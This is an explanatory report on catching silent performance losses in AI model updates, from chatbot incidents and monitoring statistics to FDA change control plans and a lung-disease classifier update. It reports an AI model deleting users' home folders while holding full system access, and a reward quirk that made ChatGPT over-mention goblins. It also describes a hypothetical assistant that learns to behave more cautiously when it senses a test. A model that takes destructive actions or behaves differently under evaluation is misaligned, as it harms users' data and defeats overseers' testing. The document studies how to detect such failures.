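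Anthropic's tests had also missed that decline. In *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the results of a test that checks only the final output can look normal. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly if the user hadn't reported a problem. A report that includes permission to examine the conversation is therefore much more useful than a general complaint. OpenAI's Codex team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware that handled the request, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

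Later first-hand accounts from 2026 are mostly short. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, an anonymous web page, quotes posts from May in which the head of Codex acknowledged that GPT-5.5 had been performing worse for some users. The next day he said the team had fixed two faults but did not describe them. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that the model spent 20 minutes on a two-minute job, while another found no decline. Both could be right, since a fault may affect only some hardware or some kinds of work.

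In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, mostly when users had given the model full access to their computers without the usual protections. The model tried to create a temporary home folder by redefining the setting that points to the user's home folder, then deleted the real folder by mistake. Sottiaux didn't compare the model with earlier versions, so the fault may not have been new. A failure this rare would almost certainly go unnoticed in a small release, and a test suite that runs in a disposable copy of a computer might not record the deletion as harm. *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), OpenAI's opening notice of an October incident, gives no cause.

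Published incidents are a selected sample. Someone has to notice a loss, and the company has to find the cause and decide to publish, so tradeoffs that nobody notices never appear. Companies also have a reputation to protect, and how much they disclose is in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected suggestions that it had not been open about Claude Code, pointing to its full account of the causes.

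The selection also makes release gates look worse than they are. If a gate stops 95 of 100 bad updates, only the five it missed can become public incidents, so the gate will have failed in every incident that is reported. Incident reports are therefore good evidence of how a check can fail, but they can't show how often it fails or which check prevents the most harm.

### Monitoring without correct answers

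A developer may never learn whether most of a chatbot's answers were right, so monitoring often relies on proxy measures, which are easy to record and tend to change with quality. Examples include ratings and how soon people stop using the product. OpenAI's Codex team checked whether hourly user retention was linked to hardware, software version or operating system. The analysis pointed to the same older hardware that did slightly worse in direct tests.

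Proxy measures respond only weakly to real changes. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2% of wrong answers and 0.2% of right ones. If accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, the thumbs-down rate rises from 0.56% to 0.60%. An A/B comparison needs about 550,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at a one-sided error rate of 5%. If experts checked the answers, about 5,100 from each version would be enough to detect the fall in accuracy.

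A large service can collect half a million answers quickly, but the rating could also change for other reasons. If users became harder to please and marked down 2.2% of wrong answers, the rate would also rise to 0.60%, even with the same model. An A/B comparison avoids this confusion because both groups of users become harder to please at the same time. It doesn't help if the update changes what people reward, as with GPT-4o's flattery. The developer can check that a proxy still follows quality by having experts regularly judge a small random sample of answers.

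Other systems do receive correct answers, but late. A hospital that predicts whether patients will return within 30 days learns of a return when it happens, but can't confirm that a patient has stayed away until the 30 days are over. If it used only the outcomes confirmed by day ten, every one would be a return. The hospital therefore can't fairly compare an update in use for a week with one in use for a year unless it waits for the full 30 days or compares both groups of patients after the same number of days.

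### Drift alarms and control charts

A drift alarm needs no correct answers. It compares recent inputs or outputs with those from a reference period and alerts the developer when the difference passes a threshold. One widely used measure, the population stability index, sorts cases into categories and adds up the following quantity for each:

(recent share − reference share) × log(recent share/reference share).

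A common rule of thumb treats an index below 0.1 as stable. If requests in Spanish doubled from 5% to 10% of the total, the index would be only about 0.04, which would not set off an alarm even though the system might be bad at Spanish. False alarms are also common, because harmless changes in what people ask about can trigger them. An update can also make a system worse without any change in the inputs, and the index would not detect this.

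Changes in outputs are more useful for checking an update, especially when the developer breaks them down by subgroup. After the update that added laboratory results, the hospital in the study by Siddappa and colleagues could have counted how many patients without results were on the alert list. It could have done so without knowing which of them doctors would later admit.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after GPT-5.1 came out, and that its use grew further in later models. No test had flagged the change. The company eventually sorted its traffic by users' settings and found that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, making mentions about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI traced this to a training reward that tended to favour answers mentioning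 such creatures. The mentions had also spread to responses without that personality, so switching it off did not fully solve the problem.

When correct answers are available, a control chart can track each subgroup's error rate over time. The simplest kind raises an alarm when one period's result is more than three standard errors above normal. Suppose a subgroup usually has an error rate of 10% and the developer checks 200 of its cases each week. The standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the alarm limit is about 16.4%. If an update raises the true error rate to 13%, the result will exceed that limit in only about one week in 11.

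A cumulative sum chart detects small, lasting losses sooner because it keeps a running total of them:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's error rate − 11.5%).

The 11.5% is halfway between the normal rate and the rate the developer wants to detect. In normal weeks the total tends to fall back to zero, but after the update it grows by an average of 1.5 points a week. If the alarm is set at 7.4 points, the chart detects the loss after about six weeks on average and gives roughly as few false alarms as the simpler chart. If the correct answers take 30 days to arrive, detection takes 30 days longer.

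The developer also has to decide how many false alarms to tolerate. With 20 such subgroups, the simpler chart would produce about three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Raising the limits would reduce false alarms but delay detection of real losses, especially in small subgroups. As in any search across subgroups, the developer should confirm an alarm on new cases before blaming the update.

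### When a correct warning looks wrong

In medicine, a model can change the outcomes that doctors would use to judge it, so it appears less accurate the better doctors respond to its warnings. Suppose it warns that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and 60 of them would without treatment. If doctors respond and prevent two thirds of these cases, only 20 patients deteriorate. Judging by the records, 20% of the warnings were right, when the true figure was 60%.

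Retraining on these records can turn the apparent loss into a real one. The new version would learn that patients with clear warning signs usually do well, without learning that they did well because doctors treated them. It would then give fewer warnings for the patients the old version had helped.

The same effect can distort a shadow run. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients who would all deteriorate without a warning, the old version is in use, the new one runs unseen, and each correctly identifies 80 patients. Both identify the same 60, and each finds 20 that the other misses. If warnings prevent half of the deteriorations they predict, the results are as follows.

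| Patients identified by | Would deteriorate untreated | Received a warning | Actually deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 60 | Yes | 30 |
| Old version only | 20 | Yes | 10 |
| New version only | 20 | No | 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

The old version appears to have identified 40 of the 60 patients who deteriorated (67%), and the new version 50 (83%). The two are equally good, but the new one looks better because nobody acted on its warnings. For the same reason, a worse update could pass a non-inferiority test, however many patients the hospital included. If the hospital then started using the new version, its apparent performance would drop.

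A hospital can try to correct for treatment statistically, but this requires good records of what doctors did and why. It can also judge warnings by something that treatment can't change, such as a blood sample taken before treatment, if one exists for that illness.

A more reliable approach is to randomly assign each patient to one version, which then sends any warnings for that patient. Patients flagged by both versions get a warning either way. About half of those flagged by only one version get no warning, and the hospital can use their outcomes to estimate how often each version's extra warnings were right. It can also compare patients' outcomes under the two versions, which matters more than the accuracy of the warnings. Some patients will miss a warning that the other version would have sent, but this happens whenever a hospital uses only one version. Doctors and an ethics committee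 would still need to agree that neither version was known to be safer.

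## How regulators authorise changes to medical software in advance

Medical regulators normally authorise a fixed product. A company that wants to sell a diagnostic program submits evidence about one version, and the authorisation covers that version. If the company later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again. Approval can take more than a year for some AI devices, according to Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*. They also count 53,315 applications to change the 1,678 devices that had gone through the strictest US approval process by the end of 2024. That is about 32 per device, though most of these devices contain no AI. (The article gives the average as 3,177, apparently because of a lost decimal point.)

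A company can avoid applying again by leaving its software unchanged. But then it can't use new data to fix known weaknesses, and the software may perform worse as patients and equipment change.

### Why an evaluation goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a more extreme version of the problem. At present, developers release the same model that evaluators tested, so the evaluation report describes what people use. If the model kept adjusting its weights during use, the report would become less accurate with every adjustment.

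The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Some users object to its refusals, most of them for honest reasons. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it gradually refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it. It might also learn about security flaws from researchers, or become more cautious whenever a conversation resembles a test. Constant testing might not help, because the assistant could learn from the tests too.

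This example is hypothetical, and according to the essay, the leading models don't yet learn this way. Developers who release separate updates can test each one first, although an outside evaluator could hardly keep up with releases as frequent as Cursor's. Solaiman (2025) makes a similar point about medical devices in *From Bench to Bedside*. Device rules have typically covered "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, but an adaptive algorithm may behave differently from the version the regulator approved.

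The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several remedies, including logs of what a model has learned and a limit on how far the model can drift before someone has to evaluate it again. It describes none of them as fully developed. A drift limit could trigger a new test but couldn't replace one, because in the experiments on forgetting, drift was a poor guide to how much a model had lost.

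Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the regulator authorises a device together with a list of future changes and a procedure for making and testing them. The authorisation also covers later versions, as long as each one follows the procedure and passes the tests. The regulator doesn't see the results before release, so it depends on those tests to stop a harmful update.

### The US law and guidance

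In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over plans for future device changes by adding section 515C to the main US law on medical devices. A company doesn't need a new application for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan, provided the device keeps its intended use. The FDA can require a plan to include performance standards, labelling, and a duty to notify people if the device doesn't work as planned.

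The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what the agency expects. A revised version (2025), issued the following August, keeps the same three-part structure. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), a trade newsletter, describes the change as the removal of references to the Biden administration's AI policy.

The guidance is not binding, and a company can propose another approach that satisfies the law. But if a company departs from its authorised plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can ask a court to stop its sale or seize it.

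The law also restricts which version of a device can serve as a reference for other products. Many makers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version that the FDA reviewed, without any later changes made under the plan. This partly protects against bio-creep from one product to the next. However, once the FDA clears a later application that includes those changes, the changed device can become a reference too.

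### The three parts of a plan

A plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists each change the company intends to make and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the company can test. A plan to "improve the model" would be too vague to review. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, supporting another model of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup on which there was previously too little data.

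In the description, the company also states how often it expects to update the device and whether software will make the changes automatically. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, but it treats them as more complex and suggests that companies limit what the software can change. It advises companies to discuss such plans with the agency before applying.

Some changes apply everywhere, while others adapt a device to one hospital or even one patient. The company has to explain which local conditions justify a local version. Local versions may fit their patients better, but they are much harder to test. If 50 hospitals each had their own version, and each version needed 1,110 cases to rule out a 2-point loss, the company would need 55,500 cases.

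The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will make and test each change. The third, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias. It compares the original device with a version containing each change on its own, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. The GPT-4o update shows why the combined effect matters, since each of its main changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

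### What the protocol requires

The protocol must explain where new data will come from, how experts will establish the right answers, and how the company will keep test data away from the people developing the model. Test data should represent the device's intended patients and settings, and should generally come from several hospitals that supplied no training data. If companies plan to reuse a test set, the FDA also asks how they will limit what they learn about it from repeated results.

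The company describes which parts of the model can change during retraining and what will trigger it, such as a fixed date, a certain amount of new data, or signs that the incoming data have changed.

The company needs to set the measures, statistical methods and acceptance criteria for its performance tests in advance. The tests should cover the characteristics the company wants to improve and any others the change might affect. For example, the FDA asks how a company will make sure that a gain in sensitivity (detecting sick patients) doesn't cause an unacceptable loss of specificity (clearing healthy ones).

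The guidance recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. This is better than using either reference alone, but it doesn't fully protect improvements from earlier updates. Suppose each comparison allows a loss of up to 2 points of accuracy, and the first update raises accuracy by 6 points. Four later updates could each lose 2 points and still pass both comparisons, leaving the device 2 points less accurate than the original. A company could prevent this by also comparing each update with the best earlier version.

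The update procedures cover how the new version reaches users and what they are told about it. The label should say that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. After an update, it should describe the change, the evidence for it and the device's current performance, but not planned changes that haven't happened. The FDA also asks whether the company will run the new version on past patients' data, and whether it will tell anyone if a patient's result changes in a clinically significant way. This is the closest the guidance comes to asking companies to report individual negative flips.

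The FDA asks about subgroups throughout. It asks whether the data adequately represent people by characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and disease severity, and by combinations of these. It also asks which high-risk groups the company will test separately, how it will detect changes in the software's performance for a group after release, and what it will do if it discovers an at-risk group that nobody had considered. These questions cover many of the problems found in the subgroup studies, but they are prompts for the company to answer, and the FDA says not all apply to every device.

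### When a change fails or falls outside the plan

If an update misses its acceptance criteria and the company can't resolve the failure, the company must record the result and keep the old version in place. It can test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as faulty testing equipment. This exception is reasonable, but it could weaken the test if companies used it freely. An unacceptable update with a 5% chance of passing would have a nearly 10% chance overall if it got a second independent attempt after failing the first.

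If a change isn't in the plan, the company follows the ordinary rules and works out whether the change is significant enough to need a new application. A planned change will probably need one too if the company doesn't follow the protocol. Revising the plan usually also requires an application, so a company can't loosen its criteria after an update fails and then release the update under the same authorisation.

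### An example from intensive care

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Before releasing the new version, it must show that false alarms have fallen significantly and that sensitivity is within a set non-inferiority margin of the original device's. If the update passes, the manufacturer changes the label, informs users, records the work and releases the new version without applying to the FDA.

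The example gives no number for the margin. Suppose it is 3 percentage points, and retraining changes the result for 10% of episodes of instability, either from detected to missed or the reverse. If the two versions are equally sensitive, the company needs about 690 episodes for an 80% chance of passing at a one-sided error rate of 5%. If one patient in 20 has an episode, it needs data from nearly 14,000 patients. A subgroup with a tenth of those patients would contribute about 69 episodes, enough to reliably rule out only losses of 9.5 points or more.

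In a second version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. This might be very useful, but the company can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

The other examples draw the line in similar ways.

| Hypothetical device | Planned change | Main requirement | Change needing a new application |
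|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Run on more phones and tablets | Suitable camera; performance equivalent to the original | Use a heat-sensing camera, or offer the software directly to patients |
| Ventilator advice | Retrain for patients with one condition at particular sites | More consistent settings; acceptable outcomes and rates of harm | Establish the right answers by a method not in the protocol |
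| Shoulder ultrasound | Detect abnormalities more accurately | Significantly better sensitivity and specificity | Claim better performance in a subset of children |
| Feeding-tube X-rays | Find more misplaced tubes; support more machines | Sensitivity reaches a set target; equivalent results on new machines | Detect collapsed lungs as well |
| Cancer imaging | Find lesions faster | Sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level | Use on new kinds of patients, or change the drug dose |

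These requirements offer different amounts of protection. In the cancer example, an update could make the device perform much worse and still meet the fixed minimum, if the original device performed well above it. In the shoulder example, the device must improve overall, but the summary mentions no separate test for children. An update that made the device worse for some children might therefore pass, even though the company would need permission to claim that it had become better for them. The FDA says real plans should contain much more detail than these summaries, so an actual plan could include a separate test for children.

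### What the guidance leaves to the company

The guidance sets no standard margin, error rate or minimum number of cases. Instead, the company proposes how it will determine the sample size and explains which clinical considerations lie behind its acceptance criteria. Some freedom is reasonable, since mistakes do more harm with some devices than with others. FDA reviewers can ask for changes to a plan, or authorise the device without it.

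The FDA's guidance sets no minimum size for subgroups. The FDA asks whether a company plans to collect extra cases from small groups, but a reviewer has to decide whether the resulting evidence is strong enough. Two companies with similar devices could therefore receive authorisation for plans that protect the same subgroup very differently.

### Similar schemes elsewhere

In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published five shared principles for predetermined change control plans, which set out changes to a device in advance. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the device's whole life. The principles helped the agencies describe plans in the same way, but they are not law and don't require any agency to accept a plan that another has authorised.

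The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach in binding law. Most AI medical devices that need an outside assessment count as high-risk. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the company defined in advance and included in its original technical documents don't count as substantial.

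The Act doesn't say how detailed that advance description has to be. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, add that the Act's concept of a substantial modification doesn't match any in the EU's medical device law, which also controls changes. A company could therefore satisfy one law and still need approval under the other. Until official standards settle the matter, Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documents. If this cautious reading counts improvements as alterations, it could apply to most worthwhile retraining, unless the company had described the expected improvement beforehand.

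Japan has allowed planned changes under its IDATEN scheme since 2020. Once the regulator confirms a company's change plan, the company can make a planned change by notifying the regulator beforehand instead of seeking a new approval. The notifications give the authorities a record of every change, whereas under a US plan the company mostly keeps the records itself.

### The position in December 2026

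The FDA's August 2025 guidance on plans for AI devices is still current. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency made it a priority for the coming year to finish its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, which has been a draft since January 2025. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images.

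Companies find it harder to write a plan for generative devices because they can't list every acceptable answer in advance. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how to assess these devices' risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper creates no new duties. According to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, the FDA's approach would base risk on how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. The Chamber supports that approach but wants the FDA to refine it. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that FDA and MHRA officials were still discussing suitable rules at a conference in October.

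Regulators in different countries have moved closer to a common approach. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finished a document on adopting predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). It gives principles for regulators and lists what companies' plans should contain, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* says the document covers only software. Each country still has to decide whether to put it into practice.

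The EU AI Act's high-risk rules don't yet apply to medical devices, so companies have to handle updates under the existing device rules. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2027, but a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to August 2, 2028. Khan and Saeed explain that the amendment also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

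### The case for and against advance authorisation

The main argument for these plans is that patients get improvements sooner. Suppose an update raises a device's sensitivity by 2 percentage points, and doctors use the device on 10,000 people with the disease each year. The new version would find 200 more of them a year, and a year's wait for approval would mean missing those people. Carvalho and colleagues argue that plans also spare regulators repeated reviews and tell users what kinds of changes to expect. They mostly discuss how plans should work, so their argument isn't evidence that patients have benefited.

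A plan also makes the company set its margin and statistical method before it knows the results, so it has less freedom to choose a measure that favours the update. This helps only if the regulator has checked that the criteria are strict enough.

However, a plan can test only for problems that someone has foreseen. Adding laboratory results to the hospital model reduced performance mainly for patients without results, which a protocol that checked only age, sex and ethnicity could have missed. The FDA's question about newly discovered groups would help only if the company looked for such groups after release. Patients and medical practice may also change so much that a sensible plan becomes outdated, even if it permits only a narrow list of changes.

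Outsiders may also not know what standard an update has passed. The FDA recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, but companies can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A hospital might know that an update met its criteria without knowing how large a loss in performance those criteria allowed. Khan and Saeed cite a study of devices authorised in 2024 that found wide variation in how much companies disclosed. Subgroup results and the size of the permitted loss reveal little about how to build a model, so there is a good case for publishing them even when the training methods stay secret.

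Checks after release may be weak too. The company tests its own update and keeps the results. When it later applies for another change, the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether the updates made under the plan were adequate. The agency expects companies to monitor their devices, but under its guidance a company can explain why it doesn't need a specific plan for monitoring performance in use. The FDA asks for a way to restore the old version only "if applicable". Inspectors can examine a company's records, though The FDA Group reported in September 2025 that the agency's device centre had lost more than 20% of its staff since the start of the Trump administration. Having fewer staff makes inspections harder, but it also makes it harder to review every update before release.

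Whether plans make patients safer depends partly on what companies would do without them. A company without a plan might leave a flawed device unchanged, or decide for itself that a modification was too small to need an application. A plan with strict tests could be safer than either, though it would remove a useful check if the alternative were a careful outside review of every update. Regulators could strengthen such plans with modest extra effort by requiring companies to report each update's results for every important subgroup, including any that the update created.

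### When the underlying model changes

A medical company may build its device on a general-purpose language model that another company controls. If the supplier retrains that model, the device can change even if the company that sells it does nothing.

Since August 2025, the EU has required suppliers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents up to date and give companies that build on their models the information they need. Suppliers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties don't require a supplier to show that a new version is at least as good as the old one at any particular task.

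Under the AI Act, a company that gives a general-purpose model a medical purpose takes on the duties for the resulting high-risk system. Khan and Saeed warn that the company may have no practical way to make a supplier hand over the necessary documents, especially a supplier outside the EU, and advise requiring them in the contract. In their example, a supplier retrains the model behind a symptom-checking chatbot, which changes the urgency it assigns to patients. They recommend that the device company repeat its tests, including those for subgroups, and return to the last validated version until a new assessment is complete. The company can return to that version only if it is still available, so the contract also needs to guarantee access to a fixed, dated model instead of an alias.

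## What the first authorised plans have delivered

The FDA has authorised change control plans for dozens of AI devices. Updates made under a plan normally don't appear in the agency's public records, so it is harder to find out how companies have used the plans.

### How many devices have a plan

Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of 168 AI devices from 2024, or 16.7%. Plans were less common in radiology, where 15 of 125 devices had one, than in other fields, where 13 of 43 did.

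The survey missed 85 AI devices. A later version of the agency's list has 253 for 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. If none of the missing devices had a plan, the share with one would fall to 11%.

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) gave a much lower figure in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. They found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices they identified from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

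These counts can't all be right. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 AI devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. Adding those 22 to the 28 from 2024 gives 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found across all specialties over three years. Poor records may partly explain the discrepancy. The FDA's database and the device's own summary disagreed for nine of the 34 radiology devices, so a count depends on which record a team uses. By any of these counts, most AI devices have no plan, though the number with plans is growing in radiology.

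Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a missed opportunity and suspect that unidentified barriers contribute to it. One possible reason is that the ordinary route is fairly quick for many AI devices. In Almarie and colleagues' sample, the FDA took a median of 151 days to clear devices substantially equivalent to older ones. A company that rarely changes its software may see little reason to write a plan.

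### What the public summaries leave out

A hospital that wants to know how an update might affect its patients can start with the FDA's public summary of the device, but many summaries contain little about the people in the tests. Almarie and colleagues found that 77 of the 168 summaries reported these people's sex, race or ethnicity, with sex in 73 and race or ethnicity in 26. These details show who was in the test, but not how well the device worked for each group.

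Only 49 summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, but some devices, such as ultrasound machines, don't produce a diagnosis that could be scored this way. The FDA may also have seen data missing from the summaries, because it reviews more than it publishes. The survey itself contains errors, such as listing the lung-scan software Fibresolve as a tool for measuring liver disease. Its counts are probably more reliable than its descriptions of individual devices.

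Many summaries also leave out details of the plans themselves. According to Eglovitch, 90% of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined had a public list of the intended changes, 83% a protocol for making and testing them, 74% an account of how users would learn of a change, and 72% an impact assessment. Where companies explained how they would tell users, 70% planned to change the label or instructions and only 30% to contact users directly, so a doctor who doesn't reread the label could miss an update.

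The radiology review scored the public documentation of each plan out of 8, and the average was 5. It reports that the summaries left out continuous performance monitoring and predefined triggers for retraining. Without this information, a hospital can't tell how the company would notice a silent tradeoff after release.

None of these surveys counts the updates companies have released under their plans. Almarie and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess changes made after authorisation. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, a trade article, similarly reports little visibility into whether plans deliver the efficiencies companies want.

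### An update to a lung-disease classifier

A detailed public account exists for one update, to Fibresolve, a tool from the California company IMVARIA. Fibresolve examines chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease with no known cause. Doctors must distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases. When the scan is inconclusive, they may have to remove lung tissue surgically, which carries serious risks. Fibresolve labels each scan either "suggestive" of the disease or "inconclusive". The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024.

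*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2 and compares it with version 1. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 keeps the old network and adds a vision transformer, which divides the scan into patches and relates each patch to all the others. The added network also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath. The software combines the two networks' outputs into one result.

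If age, sex or FVC is missing, Fibresolve falls back to version 1 and gives exactly the result that version 1 would have given. It judges each patient separately, which avoids the problem in Siddappa and colleagues' study, where patients without laboratory results lost places on an alert list.

The plan allows three kinds of change: a new model design, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the scan. Version 2 combines a new design with extra inputs. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues didn't test these two changes separately, so they can't tell how much of any improvement came from each. They did test the finished version, which matters more for a release decision.

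### How the two versions compared

The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients the company had used to test version 1. Of these, 83 had the disease. The reference diagnoses came from specialists who discussed each case together, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the patients. About half the scans (137) had slices no more than 3 millimetres thick, as Fibresolve's label requires.

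The table gives the number of correct results. The last two columns follow from the published agreement rates and confidence intervals.

| Patients | Version 1 correct | Version 2 correct | Positive flips | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scans, with the disease (83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | 4 | 1 |
| All scans, without it (217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | 4 | 1 |
| Thin slices, with the disease (40) | 22 (55.0%) | 23 (57.5%) | 2 | 1 |
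| Thin slices, without it (97) | 80 (82.5%) | 82 (84.5%) | 3 | 1 |

In version 2, sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to +9.1) and specificity by 1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7). Version 2 met the plan's non-inferiority margin of 10 points for each measure, and would also have met a margin of 2 points.

These intervals are rough, because each depends on only five changed results. A more cautious calculation leaves out the positive flips and puts a 95% upper limit on the negative flip rate. That limit is about 5.6% for patients with the disease, who had one negative flip among 83, and about 2.2% for patients without it. Both are well below 10%, so the overall result holds for patients like these.

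The evidence that version 2 is better is much weaker. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, but their figures imply that the test compared how many scans each version labelled suggestive (63 for both), not how many each labelled correctly. The same test on correctness, with eight positive flips and two negative ones, gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the improvement could be due to chance.

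The gain in specificity also depends on patients whose disease the specialists could not classify. When the researchers left out these 54 patients, both versions had a specificity of 90.2%. When they also left out two other groups that earlier studies often exclude, specificity was 88.0% for version 2 and 89.0% for the original version, a difference of one patient, which isn't evidence of harm.

### What the 10-point margin allows

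Version 1 detects only 41% of patients with the disease, so a loss of 10 points would mean missing nearly a quarter of the patients it now finds. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that the margin came from the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, which for sensitivity is 31%, 10 points below the measured value.

Basing the margin on a confidence interval is a poor choice, because the interval's width depends on the size of the study and not on how much harm is acceptable. If the company had tested version 1 on half as many patients, the interval would have been wider and the same method would have allowed a loss of about 14 points. The paper gives no clinical reason for accepting a loss of 10 points.

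The updated device also had to meet fixed minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity, and it did so on the full set of scans. On the thin-slice scans, the interval for specificity runs from 76.0% to 90.4%, so the true value could be below the minimum.

These minimums come from a study design that the agency had criticised. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the review of version 1, explains that the company compared the device's sensitivity with that of a cautious panel of experts and its specificity with a fixed 80%. The agency objected that both comparisons favoured the device.

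The margin could also permit bio-creep. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say the plan compares updates with the version that the FDA originally authorised, but the FDA's public summary of the plan (2025) describes a comparison with the prior version. The two versions are the same for the first update. If each later update is compared only with the version before it, the fixed minimums would be the only limit on the total loss.

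It is also unclear how early the company set its criteria. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues state that the plan was part of the original authorisation in 2024. But the FDA's review of version 1 doesn't mention a plan, and the agency cleared one as an addition to the device on November 7, 2025. By then the company knew how version 1 had performed on these 300 patients. Several of the same researchers had also published a 2025 study of a Fibresolve classifier that used other data as well as scans. Nothing shows that they had already tried version 2 on the 300 patients, but if they had, setting the margin in the plan would have offered little protection.

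### Patients for whom the test is weak evidence

The plan required the company to confirm non-inferiority in subgroups before releasing an update. The published subgroup results don't confirm it. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call them exploratory and report that the two versions' confidence intervals overlap in every group, which doesn't rule out an unacceptable loss. The company may have done stricter tests that it hasn't published.

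The patients were 85.7% White, so about 43 were not. If the disease was as common among those 43 as in the whole group, about 12 of them had it. Even with no negative flips among those 12, the 95% upper limit on the negative flip rate would be 22%.

The fallback group is also small. Of the 29 patients without an FVC measurement, eight had the disease, and version 1 detected five of them. The confidence interval for this sensitivity runs from 30.6% to 86.3%, so the group is too small to tell how well the fallback works. However, the update can't make the fallback worse, because these patients still get version 1's results.

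Among patients with preserved lung function (an FVC above 75% of the expected value), sensitivity was 11.8% for both versions, so the update brought no measured improvement in the patients whose disease is hardest to see on a scan. These patients are often at an early stage, when finding the disease could be especially useful.

Reusing the same patients also carried over the weaknesses of the first study. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, and the FDA warned that the results might not apply to newer scanners and methods. The agency considered the benefits of version 1 highly uncertain and required the company to study the device on modern scans after release. The paper on version 2 gives no results from that study. The comparison therefore can't reveal a loss that appears only with newer equipment.

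### The case for testing this way

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not a new independent validation, that some subgroups were small, and that the device still performs poorly on mild disease. They argue that comparing two versions on a locked set of well-diagnosed patients is far more efficient than a new clinical study for every revision. The company has an interest in this argument. Its chief executive, Joshua Reicher, is one of the paper's five authors, and three of the five also worked on the original study, Ahmad, Mooney and colleagues' *A Machine Learning System to Indicate Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Non-Invasively* (2024).

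The argument is still reasonable for a first update, because the disease is uncommon and few hospitals could quickly assemble hundreds of patients with tissue samples. The argument becomes weaker with each new version, because the developers learn more about the same 300 patients every time. Adding even a modest number of recent scans to each test would reduce that problem and show whether the results hold on current equipment.

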